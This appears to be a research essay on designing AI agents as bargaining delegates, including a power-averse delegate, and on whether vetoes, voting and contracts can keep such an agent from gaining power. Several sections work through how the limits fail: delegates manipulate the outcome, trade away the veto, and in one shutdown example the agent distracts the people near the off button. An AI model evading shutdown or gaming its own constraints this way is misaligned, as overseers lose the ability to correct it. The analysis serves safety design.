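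The delegates can have different bargaining weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory, so a theory with more credence has more influence on the solution. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the task delegate, since they mainly want to see what the agent does in pursuit of its task. With the smaller contract, if Restraint has a weight of 10% and the others 45% each, the chance of Expand rises from 4/15 to 1/2. As Restraint's weight shrinks towards zero, the chance approaches 3/5, above which Restraint would do worse than the default. At a weight of 60% or more, Restraint gets Modest for certain. The veto therefore guarantees Restraint the value of the default, and its weight determines how much more it gets.

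### Other disagreement points

A person who weighs moral theories doesn't actually negotiate between them, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible choices. One candidate is external to the bargaining, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Another is the *anti-utopia point*, which gives every theory the lowest utility that any available option has for it. These utilities usually come from different options, so there may be no single option that produces them all. A third is the *random dictator point*, which is the result of drawing one theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and taking the option that is best according to that theory.

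The charity's agent behaves quite differently under each. Here the three delegates have equal weight and the options are again Wait, Modest and Expand:

| Disagreement point | Utilities | Solution without lotteries | Chance of Expand with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0, 0, 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Anti-utopia | 0, 0, −6 | Modest | 7/15 |
| Random dictator | 5⅓, 5⅓, −4 | no agreement | 5/9 |

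The random dictator point is a lottery with a 2/3 chance that Health or Climate is drawn and picks Expand, and a 1/3 chance that Restraint is drawn and picks Wait. None of the three actions is better than this lottery for every delegate, but some mixtures of Modest and Expand are. Restraint can refuse any agreement that leaves it worse off than the disagreement point, but in the last two rows the disagreement point already includes much of what the designer wanted Restraint to prevent.

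Adding an option that nobody wants can also move the anti-utopia point. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has four applications for a charitable grant, one of which proposes to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of learning about migraine. This application scores 0 on a view that counts only humans and −50 on a view that counts all species. Abdullah should obviously choose among the other three as he would without it, but the −50 changes the anti-utopia point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to calculate the point only from the *Pareto frontier*, which excludes any option if another is better on some theory and no worse on the rest.

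The same flaw would let the charity's delegates manipulate the outcome. Suppose Health proposes a fourth action, which nobody intends to carry out, worth 0 to Health and Climate and −20 to Restraint. If the agent calculates the anti-utopia point from all the options, Restraint's disagreement utility falls from −6 to −20. The product is then 171 for Modest and 896 for Expand, so Expand replaces Modest. Calculating the point from the Pareto frontier prevents this, because Wait is better than the new action for Restraint and no worse for the others.

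Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and the theories then make deals from that starting point. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example in which both theories would gain from a deal. Jane is equally torn between a theory on which extra births are good and one on which they are bad. If the first theory spends its half of her savings on a fertility programme and the second spends its half on a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Both theories would rather all the money went on malaria nets.

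If talks fail under this arrangement, each theory presumably spends its own share as it likes. This is a poor substitute for a veto, because Restraint could leave its third of the charity's budget unspent while Health and Climate pooled the other two thirds and took over the data centre. Restraint could instead spend its third on undoing their work, which would give all three delegates a reason to make a deal, as in Jane's case.

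An agent that someone builds does have a default, because its program has to do something when a proposal fails. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) studies committees in which talks may break down and leave each member with a fixed amount. When decisions must be unanimous, a member's equilibrium payoff always rises with the amount it would get in a breakdown. This doesn't hold under weaker majority rules, presumably because the others can leave out a member that demands a lot in return for its consent. In an agent whose delegates all have vetoes, then, Health has reason to look for actions that make the later default worse for Restraint, such as signing the larger contract, and Restraint needs a veto over those actions too.

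The solution also depends on which decisions the delegates take together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She is equally torn between two theories, and each cares strongly about one choice and slightly about the other:

| Scores on the two theories | Kill one | Let two die |
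|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction prevention | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately and uses the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution has her toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she treats them as one choice, she can let two die and give to extinction prevention, a combination that both theories score at 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on how choices are grouped as a defect, because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once and there is no privileged way to divide them up. It was one reason they tentatively ranked the bargaining approach, in an earlier version of their paper, below at least one version of its main rival, which maximises the average of the theories' scores, weighted by credence. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to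 Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves open which approach is better.

The value of Restraint's veto depends on how decisions are divided, because the delegates block Expand and Decommission when they are proposed separately but accept them as a package.

### Multiplying before averaging

The Nash solution averages each delegate's utility over the possible outcomes and then multiplies the averages. An agent could instead multiply the utilities within each outcome and then average the products. The two rules agree when each action's outcome is certain, but they differ over lotteries. Suppose outcome A gives two delegates gains of 4 and 0, B gives them 0 and 4, and C gives them 1 each. A fair coin between A and B gives each delegate an expected gain of 2. The product of these expected gains is 4, compared with 1 for C, so the Nash solution selects the coin. An agent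 that maximises the expected product chooses C, because the product is 0 in both A and B.

The second rule is attractive for a power limit because a zero from one delegate makes the product zero, however much the others would gain. If Restraint gives zero to every outcome above the limit, Health and Climate can't make such an outcome worth choosing. The rule also handles uncertainty better than an absolute prohibition. A one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the limit lowers an action's score by only about a billionth, so it doesn't paralyse the agent. For the same reason, the agent will sometimes accept a large risk of breaking the limit. It prefers a 90% chance of a product of 1, with a 10% chance of breaking the limit, to a certain product of 0.5.

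A.H. tested this rule on the shutdown problem. The agent again acts twice, once before somebody can press the button and once after. One delegate scores only progress on the task, from 0 to 1. The other scores the response to the button: zero if somebody presses it and the agent carries on, a positive number if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down, and a fixed number c if nobody presses it. The agent maximises the expected product of the two scores. Once somebody has pressed the button, carrying on makes the product zero however well the task is going, so the agent shuts down, provided that the task score after a shutdown is above zero.

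But it isn't indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Let p be the probability of a press after the first action, v the product the agent expects if there is a press, and w the product if there isn't. The expected product is:

pv + (1 − p)w

The agent gains by making a press less likely if w is larger than v, and by making it more likely if v is larger.

In either case the agent will give up some progress on the task to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose the task score is 0.8 if the agent carries on and 0.2 if it shuts down, obedience scores 1, and c is 0.5. Then v is 0.2 and w is 0.4, and with an even chance of a press the expected product is 0.3. Suppose the agent could first distract the people near the button, which would lower both task scores by 0.1 and cut the chance of a press to 10%. The expected product would rise to 0.325, so the agent distracts them. If c were 0.1 instead,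 v would be larger than w, and the agent would prefer that somebody press the button. It is indifferent only if c is exactly 0.25, and a different first action would need a different value of c. A.H. notes that one could adjust the utilities so that v and w are always equal, but that this has its own problems.

Wentworth replied that A.H.'s version leaves out the main piece, the do() operations. In the original design, each delegate treats the button's state as fixed from outside, so p doesn't depend on anything the agent does. A.H. had not claimed to refute that design, and had said its use of counterfactuals was the part that remained unclear. The reply seems right, though Wentworth and Lorell were least sure of this part of their argument, because bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs might bring the incentive back.

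This remedy doesn't work directly for Restraint, because Restraint objects to the agent's power itself. If Restraint treated the amount of power as fixed from outside, it would think Expand made no difference and would have no reason to veto anything. The remedy would help if Restraint's objection depended instead on a signal, such as a freeze order from the charity's staff, because the delegates could treat the signal as fixed and would have no reason to interfere with it.

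### Threats to block everything

The Nash formula doesn't account for tactics. A critic of the shutdown proposal argued that the designer can't really allocate bargaining power among delegates that all have vetoes. Any of them could demand an equal share of whatever the agent achieves and threaten to block everything until it gets one. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how the delegate expects the others to respond.

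The same critic suggested three repairs and found fault with each. Giving favoured delegates more computing time would make the negotiations chaotic. Making some delegates' vetoes fail part of the time would weaken the protection and leave the threats in place. Building in the belief that threats don't work could spoil the agent's dealings with other agents, because the belief might be false outside the agent.

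Restraint has nothing to demand if waiting is its best outcome. But if it would like the agent to decommission its old servers, it could threaten to veto proposals it doesn't object to unless the other delegates agree. Suppose new filing software is worth 5 each to Health and Climate and nothing to Restraint. Health and Climate would each lose 2 from decommissioning the servers, so they would still gain 3 each by giving in. The threat is credible because Restraint loses nothing by waiting.

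Models of legislatures suggest that this patience greatly helps a veto holder. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) cites a result by Winter (1996) on committees dividing a sum that members value less the longer they take. As delay reduces that value by less, the members with vetoes get more, and the others' share falls towards zero. An experimental thesis on veto bargaining, summarised in *Dissertation abstract*, used Winter's framework with sums that shrank by 50% or by 5% after each failed proposal. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide than those without one, and so wasted more of the money.

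Winter's model covers a single decision, whereas Nunnari's committee meets repeatedly, and each agreement stays in force until another replaces it. In Nunnari's model, three players, one of whom has a veto, divide a fixed sum in every period. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player vote for it. If the proposal fails, the previous period's division applies again.

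In the equilibrium that Nunnari describes, the veto player ends up with nearly everything. Suppose it has 40% of the sum, a second player has 60% and a third has nothing. When the veto player proposes, it needs only one other vote, and the third player will accept less than the second. If the players value each period at three quarters of the one before, the third player will vote for a division that gives it 30%, half of what the second player has. The veto player takes the remaining 70% and the second player gets nothing. At its next turn, the veto player wins the second player's vote in the same way by offering 15%, and keeps 85%. Its share never falls between its turns, because it would veto any reduction. If the players are less patient and value each period at half the one before, the third player will accept only 15% in the first division.

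Nunnari tested the model on 96 students in San Diego, who divided 60 tokens in groups of three. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a chance of 3/4 in some sessions and 1/2 in others. The veto player's share rose over time, and it rose faster in the sessions with shorter games. Once the veto player had at least two thirds of the tokens, they still had at least that many in the next round about 97% of the time. But the students were fairer than the theory predicts. Divisions that gave everyone at least a quarter should have disappeared at once, but they survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in the longer games and 55% in the shorter ones. For patient players, the theory also allows other equilibria in which everyone keeps something.

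Restraint wants the total amount of computing to fall and, unlike Nunnari's veto player, has no use for a share of it. It could still follow the same strategy if it had the only veto and needed one other vote. It would offer Health some of Climate's computers on condition that the agent scrapped the rest, later make Climate a similar offer at Health's expense, and so on until the agent could do very little. But under the shutdown proposal, every delegate has a veto, so whichever one was about to lose its computers could refuse. The default can also be a fixed action, in which case one bad agreement doesn't become the starting point for the next.

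Nunnari examined another safeguard, limiting the veto player's right to make proposals. Letting it propose less often only slows its gains. If it can never propose, it keeps its original share and gains nothing more, at least in equilibria where small changes in the starting division have small effects and proposals are consistent. A designer could limit Restraint in the same way by letting it vote but not propose motions. The agent would then give up power only when another delegate suggested it, and Health and Climate have no reason to suggest Decommission except as part of a deal to pass something like Expand.

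## Vote trading in a moral parliament

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a small delegation can't block anything by itself and has to trade votes to get what it wants. A designer could give Restraint tradable votes, a veto, or a mixture of the two, and the mixture is the easiest to exploit.

### From negotiation to a decision

The procedure starts with one or more motions, each with several options. The delegates negotiate over votes, new options and compromises, and then each casts one vote on every motion.

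The delegates believe that a lottery will settle each motion, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting*. Under majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. In the lottery every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something for its votes. The lottery resembles the random dictator point, except that the delegates bargain first, and the winning ballot may be for a compromise.

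The option with the most votes wins, although the delegates believe that a lottery will decide. Newberry and Ord avoid a real lottery because it would sometimes select an option that nearly everyone opposes. If the delegates knew this, a majority would have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, but in an imaginary parliament they can stipulate that nobody does.

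That is harder to arrange in a working agent. Delegates that learn from experience could find out that options with a fifth of the votes never win. If the delegates are language models, their training data may include Newberry and Ord's report.

### What 20 delegates in 100 can obtain

Suppose Health and Climate have 40 delegates each, Restraint has 20, and they are voting on whether to wait or expand. As before, Expand is worth 8 each to Health and Climate and −6 to Restraint, and waiting is worth 0 to all. Without a deal, the delegates expect an 80% chance of Expand, which is worth 6.4 each to Health and Climate and −4.8 to Restraint.

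Restraint's votes would make Expand certain, so Health and Climate would each give up as much as 1.6 for them. Suppose the agent can also carry out any fraction of Decommission, and that carrying it out in full is worth −2 each to Health and Climate and 7 to Restraint. By giving up 1.6 each, Health and Climate can offer four fifths of it, which is worth 5.6 to Restraint. The best deal Restraint can get therefore leaves it at −0.4, which is better than the −4.8 it expects without a deal but worse than waiting.

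With a veto, Restraint would never have to accept less than 0, and Health and Climate could each give up nearly 8 to win it over and still come out ahead. Restraint has only 20 votes instead, so it can influence the terms on which the agent takes over the data centre but can't stop the takeover. If the others discover the real rule, it loses this influence on the motion too, because their 80 votes pass Expand without its help.

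### A veto over some matters only

A designer who finds a general veto too obstructive might limit it to the most worrying kind of proposal. Suppose Restraint can block any proposal that gives the agent lasting control of equipment, such as proposal A, but has only an ordinary vote on budgets, such as proposal B. Health and Climate can pass B without it. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Restraint | Health | Climate |
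|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A passes | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| Both pass | −7 | 8 | 8 |

Without a trade, Restraint blocks A and the others pass B. If Restraint lets A through and the others drop B, Restraint gets −2 instead of −5 and the others get 5 each instead of 3, so all of them want the trade.

Restraint has a reason to trade away its veto because the other delegates control something it cares about and can't block. Suppose it can veto A but not B. It can then allow A if the others give up B, and this trade works whenever Restraint minds B more than A and the others want A more than B. By Restraint's own measure, the agent ends up with less power than it would have had without the trade. But the agent also gains lasting control of equipment, which the designer gave Restraint the veto to prevent.

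If Restraint could veto B as well, it would block both proposals and get 0. The others' promise to drop B would then be worthless, since Restraint could block B itself. A veto over everything Restraint cares about removes this trade. But a wider veto has drawbacks, and the others can still offer things that Restraint can't get by blocking, such as Decommission.

The partial veto also gives the other delegates a reason to propose things they don't want. Suppose B is worth nothing to Health and Climate. If they leave B off the agenda, Restraint blocks A and everyone gets 0. If they propose B and Restraint expects it to pass, Restraint will let A through to get B withdrawn. Health and Climate then get 5 each, and Restraint gets −2. They can repeat this with any proposal that hurts Restraint but not them.

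The threat is weaker if passing B would lower the utility of Health and Climate by 1 each, because Restraint could refuse and expect them to back down. But delegates that bargain every week might pass B once so that Restraint believes their next threat. Bostrom's ban on blackmail among delegates presumably covers such cases. A designer could enforce it by inspecting the utility functions and rejecting any proposal that its sponsors don't want for its own sake. Health and Climate would then look for a B that is worth a little to them, such as 0.1, so that it passes the check.

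The trade between A and B also depends on the agenda. Newberry and Ord point out that if a parliament takes each decision separately, delegates can't exchange a concession on one for a concession on a later one, even if they would all prefer to. They recommend using common sense to choose a scale between separate decisions and a single motion for everything. Preventing trades between decisions may help a designer who wants to keep Restraint from bargaining away its veto.

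### Whether the trading comes to an end

Even if the delegates know that the option with the most votes wins, Restraint can trade its votes on other matters. Suppose a second motion gives the year's budget to either Health or Climate. The budget is worth 20 to whichever gets it, and Restraint doesn't care which does. Without a deal, Health and Climate tie on the budget, so each expects 10 from a coin toss and 8 from Expand.

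Restraint can offer Health its votes on the budget if Health votes against Expand. Health would get 20 instead of 18, and Expand would fail by 60 votes to 40. Climate would get nothing, so it could then offer to let Health have the budget if Health votes for Expand. That would give Health 28 and Climate 8. Restraint could then make Climate the same offer it first made to Health, and the bargaining could continue this way without end.

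These promises can cycle because the delegates can break them. *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) instead studies votes that are traded like paper ballots, so a trade is final unless the parties agree to reverse it. In the paper's model, an odd number of voters decide several yes-or-no proposals by majority, and each voter's payoff is the sum of their values for the proposals that pass. A group trades only if an immediate vote would then leave every member strictly better off than without the trade. An allocation of ballots is stable if no group can make such a trade.

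They proved that some finite series of trades always leads from the starting allocation to a stable one, whatever the number of voters and proposals. They also give examples of series that cycle forever. But if every available trade has some chance of happening next, the voters reach a stable allocation with probability one. If only pairs may trade, and they exchange no more votes than they need to change the result, every series of trades ends.

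The proof scores each voter by adding up the ballots it holds, each multiplied by how much the voter cares about that proposal. In a simple trade, a voter swaps a ballot on one proposal for a ballot on another it cares about more, so its score rises. No score can exceed what the voter would have if it held every ballot, so the trading has to stop. Some trades lower a voter's score, for instance when it gives up several ballots at once, but Casella and Palfrey show how to choose trades so that this happens only a limited number of times.

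In one of their examples, five voters hold one ballot each on two proposals:

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Without trading, both proposals would pass by three votes to two, leaving voters 3 and 4 with −1 each. Voter 3 gives voter 4 a ballot on Q in exchange for one on P. Both proposals now fail, and the two traders get 0. But voters 1 and 2 have lost 1 each, so voter 1 makes the same trade with voter 2. Both proposals pass again, voters 3 and 4 are back at −1, and nobody can improve on this allocation.

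The theorem is about majority voting and does not cover vetoes or side payments. It also assumes that nobody can break a trade. A voter in the model comes closest to a veto by starting with most of the ballots on a proposal, although this would also let the voter pass the proposal alone. Suppose Restraint starts with three of the five ballots on A, Health and Climate have one each, and all three delegates have one ballot on B. Restraint gives Health a ballot on A in exchange for Health's ballot on B. A then passes by three to two, B fails by two to one, and no group can make another trade that all its members want. This allocation is stable even though Restraint can no longer block A, so the designer cannot rely on stability alone to preserve a veto.

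### Vote trading in the laboratory

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory on 85 students in committees of five. Each student started with one vote on each of two or three issues and could see how much every member cared about each issue. A student could offer to swap a vote on one issue for a vote on another. If someone accepted, the computer showed the student who made the offer how the swap would change the result and asked for confirmation. Trading lasted two or three minutes, plus ten seconds for each trade, and then the computer cast everyone's votes.

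The experiment used three sets of preferences, one with two issues and two with three. Committees stopped at a stable allocation 76% of the time with the two-issue set and 64% of the time with each three-issue set. More than 80% stopped within one trade of stability. In all 29 cases where the theory predicted a gain or loss of votes, the students' average change was in the predicted direction.

The theory did much worse on individual trades. Only 17% to 26% of them immediately benefited both students, although random trading would have produced just 1% to 3%. More than 40% changed neither student's payoff. Students often collected votes on issues they cared about even when the extra votes didn't affect the result, perhaps as insurance against later trades. But they don't seem to have looked far ahead, because fewer than 10% of trades left both students better off at the end of the round than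 when they traded.

The most common outcome in every version was the one that would have occurred without trading. Casella and Palfrey warn that this may partly reflect the many trades that changed nothing. It is also unclear how far the results apply to software. Delegates that could calculate every possible trade would presumably make fewer pointless ones and might plan several steps ahead.

### Whether trading makes the voters better off

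Planning ahead may not help. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, review a version of the theory in which voters accept a trade if they will prefer the final result, even if the trade leaves them worse off at first. Then there may be no series of trades that leads to a stable allocation of votes. Trading also can't produce the outcome that a majority prefers to every other. If such an outcome exists, voters would get it without trading, and farsighted voters trade only to change the result.

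Shortsighted trades can leave everyone worse off. In an example by Riker and Brams, which Casella and Macé retell, three voters decide six proposals. Each voter strongly opposes two proposals and supports the other four, so all six pass by two votes to one and each voter gets a payoff of 2. Two of the voters then trade votes to defeat two proposals, one that each of them opposes. Their payoffs rise to 4, but the third voter's falls to −4. The third voter then makes a similar trade with one of them, and later with the other. All six proposals have now failed, and everyone gets 0. Each trade helped the two voters who made it but hurt the one left out by more. If all three can trade together, this outcome isn't stable, because they would agree to undo the trades.

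An agenda setter can do similar damage. In an example based on work by Câmara and Eguia, each of three voters has a favorite project, worth 3 to that voter and −2 to each of the others. The voters would reject each project on its own, and they would reject all three together because each voter would lose 1. The agenda setter splits each project in half and offers three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. The two voters whose projects are in a bill gain 0.5 each from it, so they vote for it. All three bills pass, so the voters get all three projects and lose 1 each.

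If Restraint has only a partial veto, the designer has to decide whether the veto covers bills that combine something Restraint can block with something it can't. If the veto covers them, Restraint can defeat any budget that shares a bill with an equipment purchase. If it doesn't, the other delegates can avoid the veto by attaching every equipment purchase to a budget.

Selling votes for money is no better in general. Under majority rule, a vote is worth a lot if it decides the result and nothing if it doesn't, so in a simple market no price makes supply equal demand. Economists have found a kind of equilibrium in which voters can randomise between buying and selling, but whenever any votes are traded, one voter ends up with a majority of the votes. With enough voters, the market does worse on average than simple majority voting.

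The review is more positive about systems in which the outcome is proportional to the votes, so that no single vote suddenly becomes decisive. Xefteris and Ziros found that trading votes for money in such a system leaves every voter at least as well off on average. Delegates that believe Newberry and Ord's lottery will decide the vote are in a similar position, because each extra vote adds the same amount to an option's chance of winning. But the finding assumes that voters don't know one another's preferences and that a trade is as likely to help a voter outside it as to hurt them. Neither assumption holds for Restraint, since everyone knows that Health and Climate are on the same side about power.

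Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes, whether for other votes or for money, improves welfare only under strong and rather special assumptions. They see more promise in letting voters move their own votes from one decision to another. The power-averse delegate could then save its votes for decisions about power instead of trading them away.

### Learned voting strategies

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built an early system of this kind, *Nash voting*, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory has a voting policy and an equal budget of votes for a whole series of actions. At each step, the policy can spend votes for or against any action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each policy is trained by trial and error to do as well as possible by its own theory's standard.

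Ecoffet and Lehman tested the system on grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by harming someone else. One delegate represented utilitarianism, and the other represented a theory that counts only harm the agent itself causes. When there was a single dilemma, the delegates had no reason to save votes and used them all, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When a second dilemma followed, with an unknown number of people at risk, the delegates began to save votes if the first dilemma mattered less to them.

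Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another test the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing:

| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | minus the number of people on the track |
| Counts only harm the agent causes | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise if many people are on the track, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor glitches. Instead, it always took the action favored by the theory with slightly more credence. The agent sometimes compromised if the theories had been trained without information about which opponent they would face.

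Ecoffet and Lehman also tried *variance voting*, which prevents tactical voting by putting each theory's actual preferences on a common scale and deriving its votes from them. This produced compromises, but an option that no theory favored could change the result. When they added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the other, the agent became less likely to divert the trolley in the simple dilemma, because the utilitarian theory used much of its influence to oppose doomsday.

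Under Nash voting, Restraint's power to block proposals can run out. Suppose the three delegates each have a budget of 10 votes, the credences are again 40%, 40% and 20%, and the agent will consider ten proposals like Expand. If Health and Climate each spend one vote on every proposal, their weighted total is 0.8 each time. Restraint needs more than 4 votes to beat that, so it can stop only two of the ten. Ecoffet and Lehman worried that theories might create high-stakes situations for their rivals in order to exhaust the rivals' budgets, though they didn't test this. It would be the same tactic as proposing B to get Restraint to give up its veto on A. A real veto doesn't run out, but if it covers only some matters, other delegates can still force its holder to bargain with it.

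### Language models as delegates

Delegates in Nash voting can't talk to each other, but language models can negotiate. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates a situation close to the one Restraint would face without a veto. Language models play workers who elect one of themselves each year, by majority, to set everyone's taxes. Each candidate publishes its reasoning and a tax plan before the vote. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third got about 25% less utility than the other two. Such an alliance isn't inevitable, since changing who set the taxes raised welfare in another simulation, but two delegates with a common interest can evidently form one without a programmer's help.

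Hota and Jokinen, in *NomicLaw* (2025), had language models propose rules for difficult legal cases, argue for them and vote. They tested ten models, each in groups of five copies, and also a mixed group of all ten. Each run had five rounds, and the models could remember earlier rounds. A winning proposal earned its author ten points. They used the voting patterns to measure trust and reciprocity, which would also be a natural way to look for vote trading. But an agent that earns points whenever its proposal wins, whatever the proposal says, has no equivalent of Restraint's lasting objection to power.

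Other experiments address different questions. *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* has models vote privately on moral dilemmas, then discuss them until they agree or their positions stop changing, and compares the result with human preferences. *Generative AI voting* (2026) studies models that vote on behalf of people who abstain, and reports that fair methods of collective choice are largely robust to the models' biases and inconsistencies.

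In a 2023 proposal for "Automated Parliaments", Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler argue that a parliament of AI delegates could restrain an AI that seeks power, and so reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, partly because the parliament would act faster than people. Their delegates represent duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question, the others revise it in turn, and all of them score the results.

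The experiment tested only the scoring. Three chatbots saw 40 examples of answers that people had scored separately for each moral theory, then scored 20 more the same way. Their total squared error was 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When they instead gave each answer a single score for all three theories, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6, respectively. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because one number can't match three different targets. No delegates negotiated, and none of the 20 questions was about an AI gaining power.

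The design itself would also do little to restrain delegates that agree about power. It adds up the delegates' scores, weighted by credence, and selects the answer with the highest total. If Ouwerx and colleagues added a Restraint delegate with a weight of 20%, and it gave Wait a score of 1 and Expand a score of 0 while the other delegates did the reverse, Expand would win by 0.8 to 0.2.

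## Contracts that exchange a veto for compensation

Delegates can also trade their vetoes before anyone knows which proposals will come up. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that delegates can all gain if each agrees in advance not to use some of its vetoes. They credit the idea to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Soares gives an example in which two traders, Alice and Bob, will get one of two offers with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. They can't pay each other afterwards. If each vetoes the offer that costs them money, neither offer can go through. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

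### A contract over access to data

Suppose the charity's agent needs data that belongs to hospitals and weather services. With *patchwork access*, it has separate permissions for a few databases. With *audited access*, it has one account for all of them, and people review what it does there. With *broad access*, it has the same account and nobody reviews anything. Without an agreement, it gathers what it can from the internet, which is slow and which nobody can check. A single Task delegate now stands for both Health and Climate:

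| Access | Task | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Patchwork | 1 | 2 |
| Audited | 2 | 3 |
| Broad | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell use the same numbers for two people choosing a pizza topping, though their example has one more option, which both people like best.

The agent starts with no agreement and receives three offers, one after another. Each offer is equally likely to be for patchwork, audited or broad access, and if accepted, it replaces whatever the agent has. Each delegate vetoes any change that lowers its own score. The agent always accepts the first offer, since any access is better than no agreement. If it has patchwork access, it will later accept audited access, but Restraint vetoes broad access. If it has broad access, Task vetoes everything else. If it has audited access, one delegate or the other vetoes any change.

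Both delegates prefer audited access to patchwork, yet the agent can get stuck with patchwork while it turns down offers that might have led somewhere better. So they sign a contract. Restraint will let the agent go from patchwork to broad access, and Task will let it go from broad to audited access. Each waiver can also depend on a random draw, which the agent makes once, when the delegates sign. These are the average results in 27 runs:

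| Waivers in force | Patchwork | Audited | Broad | Task's average | Restraint's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 9 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Restraint's only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 2.44 | 2.00 |
| Both | 1 | 19 | 7 | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| Restraint's always, Task's with a chance of 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

In the last row, the agent ends up with broad access exactly as often as it would without a contract. In three of the 27 runs, audited access replaces patchwork, and both delegates are better off. But Restraint has given up its veto on a gain in power, and in about 4 of the 27 runs it lets the agent go from patchwork to broad access.

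Wentworth and Lorell hold the frequency of the disputed option constant because both sides then gain regardless of their exact utilities. The delegates have no reason to insist on a constant frequency. If the chance of Task's waiver is only 5/12, Restraint averages 2.19, the same as with no contract, and the agent ends up with broad access in 10.5 runs out of 27 instead of 9. If the chance is slightly higher, Restraint gains a little and signs, even though broad access is more common than with no contract. The Nash solution would be better for Restraint, because it sets the chance at about 79% and reduces broad access to 8.25 runs.

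### Why the gaps tend to close

Before the contract, no utility function fits the agent's choices. The agent never swaps patchwork access for broad access or broad for patchwork, so a utility function would have to assign them equal value. The same is true of broad and audited access. Patchwork and audited access would then also have equal value, but the agent prefers audited access.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. They argue that the same kind of contract is then always available. The delegates allow some moves from the worse option to the third, which makes the third more common, and some moves from the third to the better option, which makes the third less common. Both effects vary continuously with the probabilities that the delegates waive their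 vetoes, so some choice of probabilities makes the effects cancel. The only net change is then that the better option replaces the worse one in some cases.

Wentworth and Lorell show that if preferences aren't strongly incomplete, the options fall into groups. The agent has no preference between options in the same group, and it prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one. Numbering the groups from the bottom gives a utility function. Delegates with vetoes therefore have a reason to keep making contracts until the agent behaves as if it had one utility function.

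Wentworth and Lorell present this as the core of an idea, not a rigorous or fully general proof. They don't predict which utility function the delegates will arrive at, because that depends on how the delegates bargain. A commenter objected that an agent with a randomised contract can still pass up sure gains much of the time. Wentworth answered that the contract needn't be the best one available, because the delegates have a reason to change the veto arrangement as long as some contract is better for all of them.

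### Every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

A more general result gives the same conclusion without following the contracts one by one. Call a policy *efficient* if no other available policy is a Pareto improvement on it. If the agent can choose between policies by lottery, then for every efficient policy there are weights, none of them negative, such that the policy maximises:

(weight × Task's expected utility) + (weight × Restraint's expected utility)

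The reason can be seen on a graph that shows every available policy as a point, with Task's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Restraint's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the points fill a shape without dents. An efficient policy lies on the upper right edge, because otherwise some point above and to the right of it would be better for both delegates. Since the shape has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights. With more delegates, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

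The economist John Harsanyi proved a closely related theorem in 1955. If a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

In the worked case, the edge of the shape passes through the second and third rows of the table of results. Between those rows, Restraint gains twice as much as Task loses, so a weight of 2 for Task and 1 for Restraint makes the two rows equally good. With these weights, patchwork access scores 4, while audited and broad access each score 7. An agent that maximised the weighted sum would accept audited or broad access in place of patchwork and be indifferent between the two. The contract produces this agent, and the chance of Task's waiver determines how it breaks the tie.

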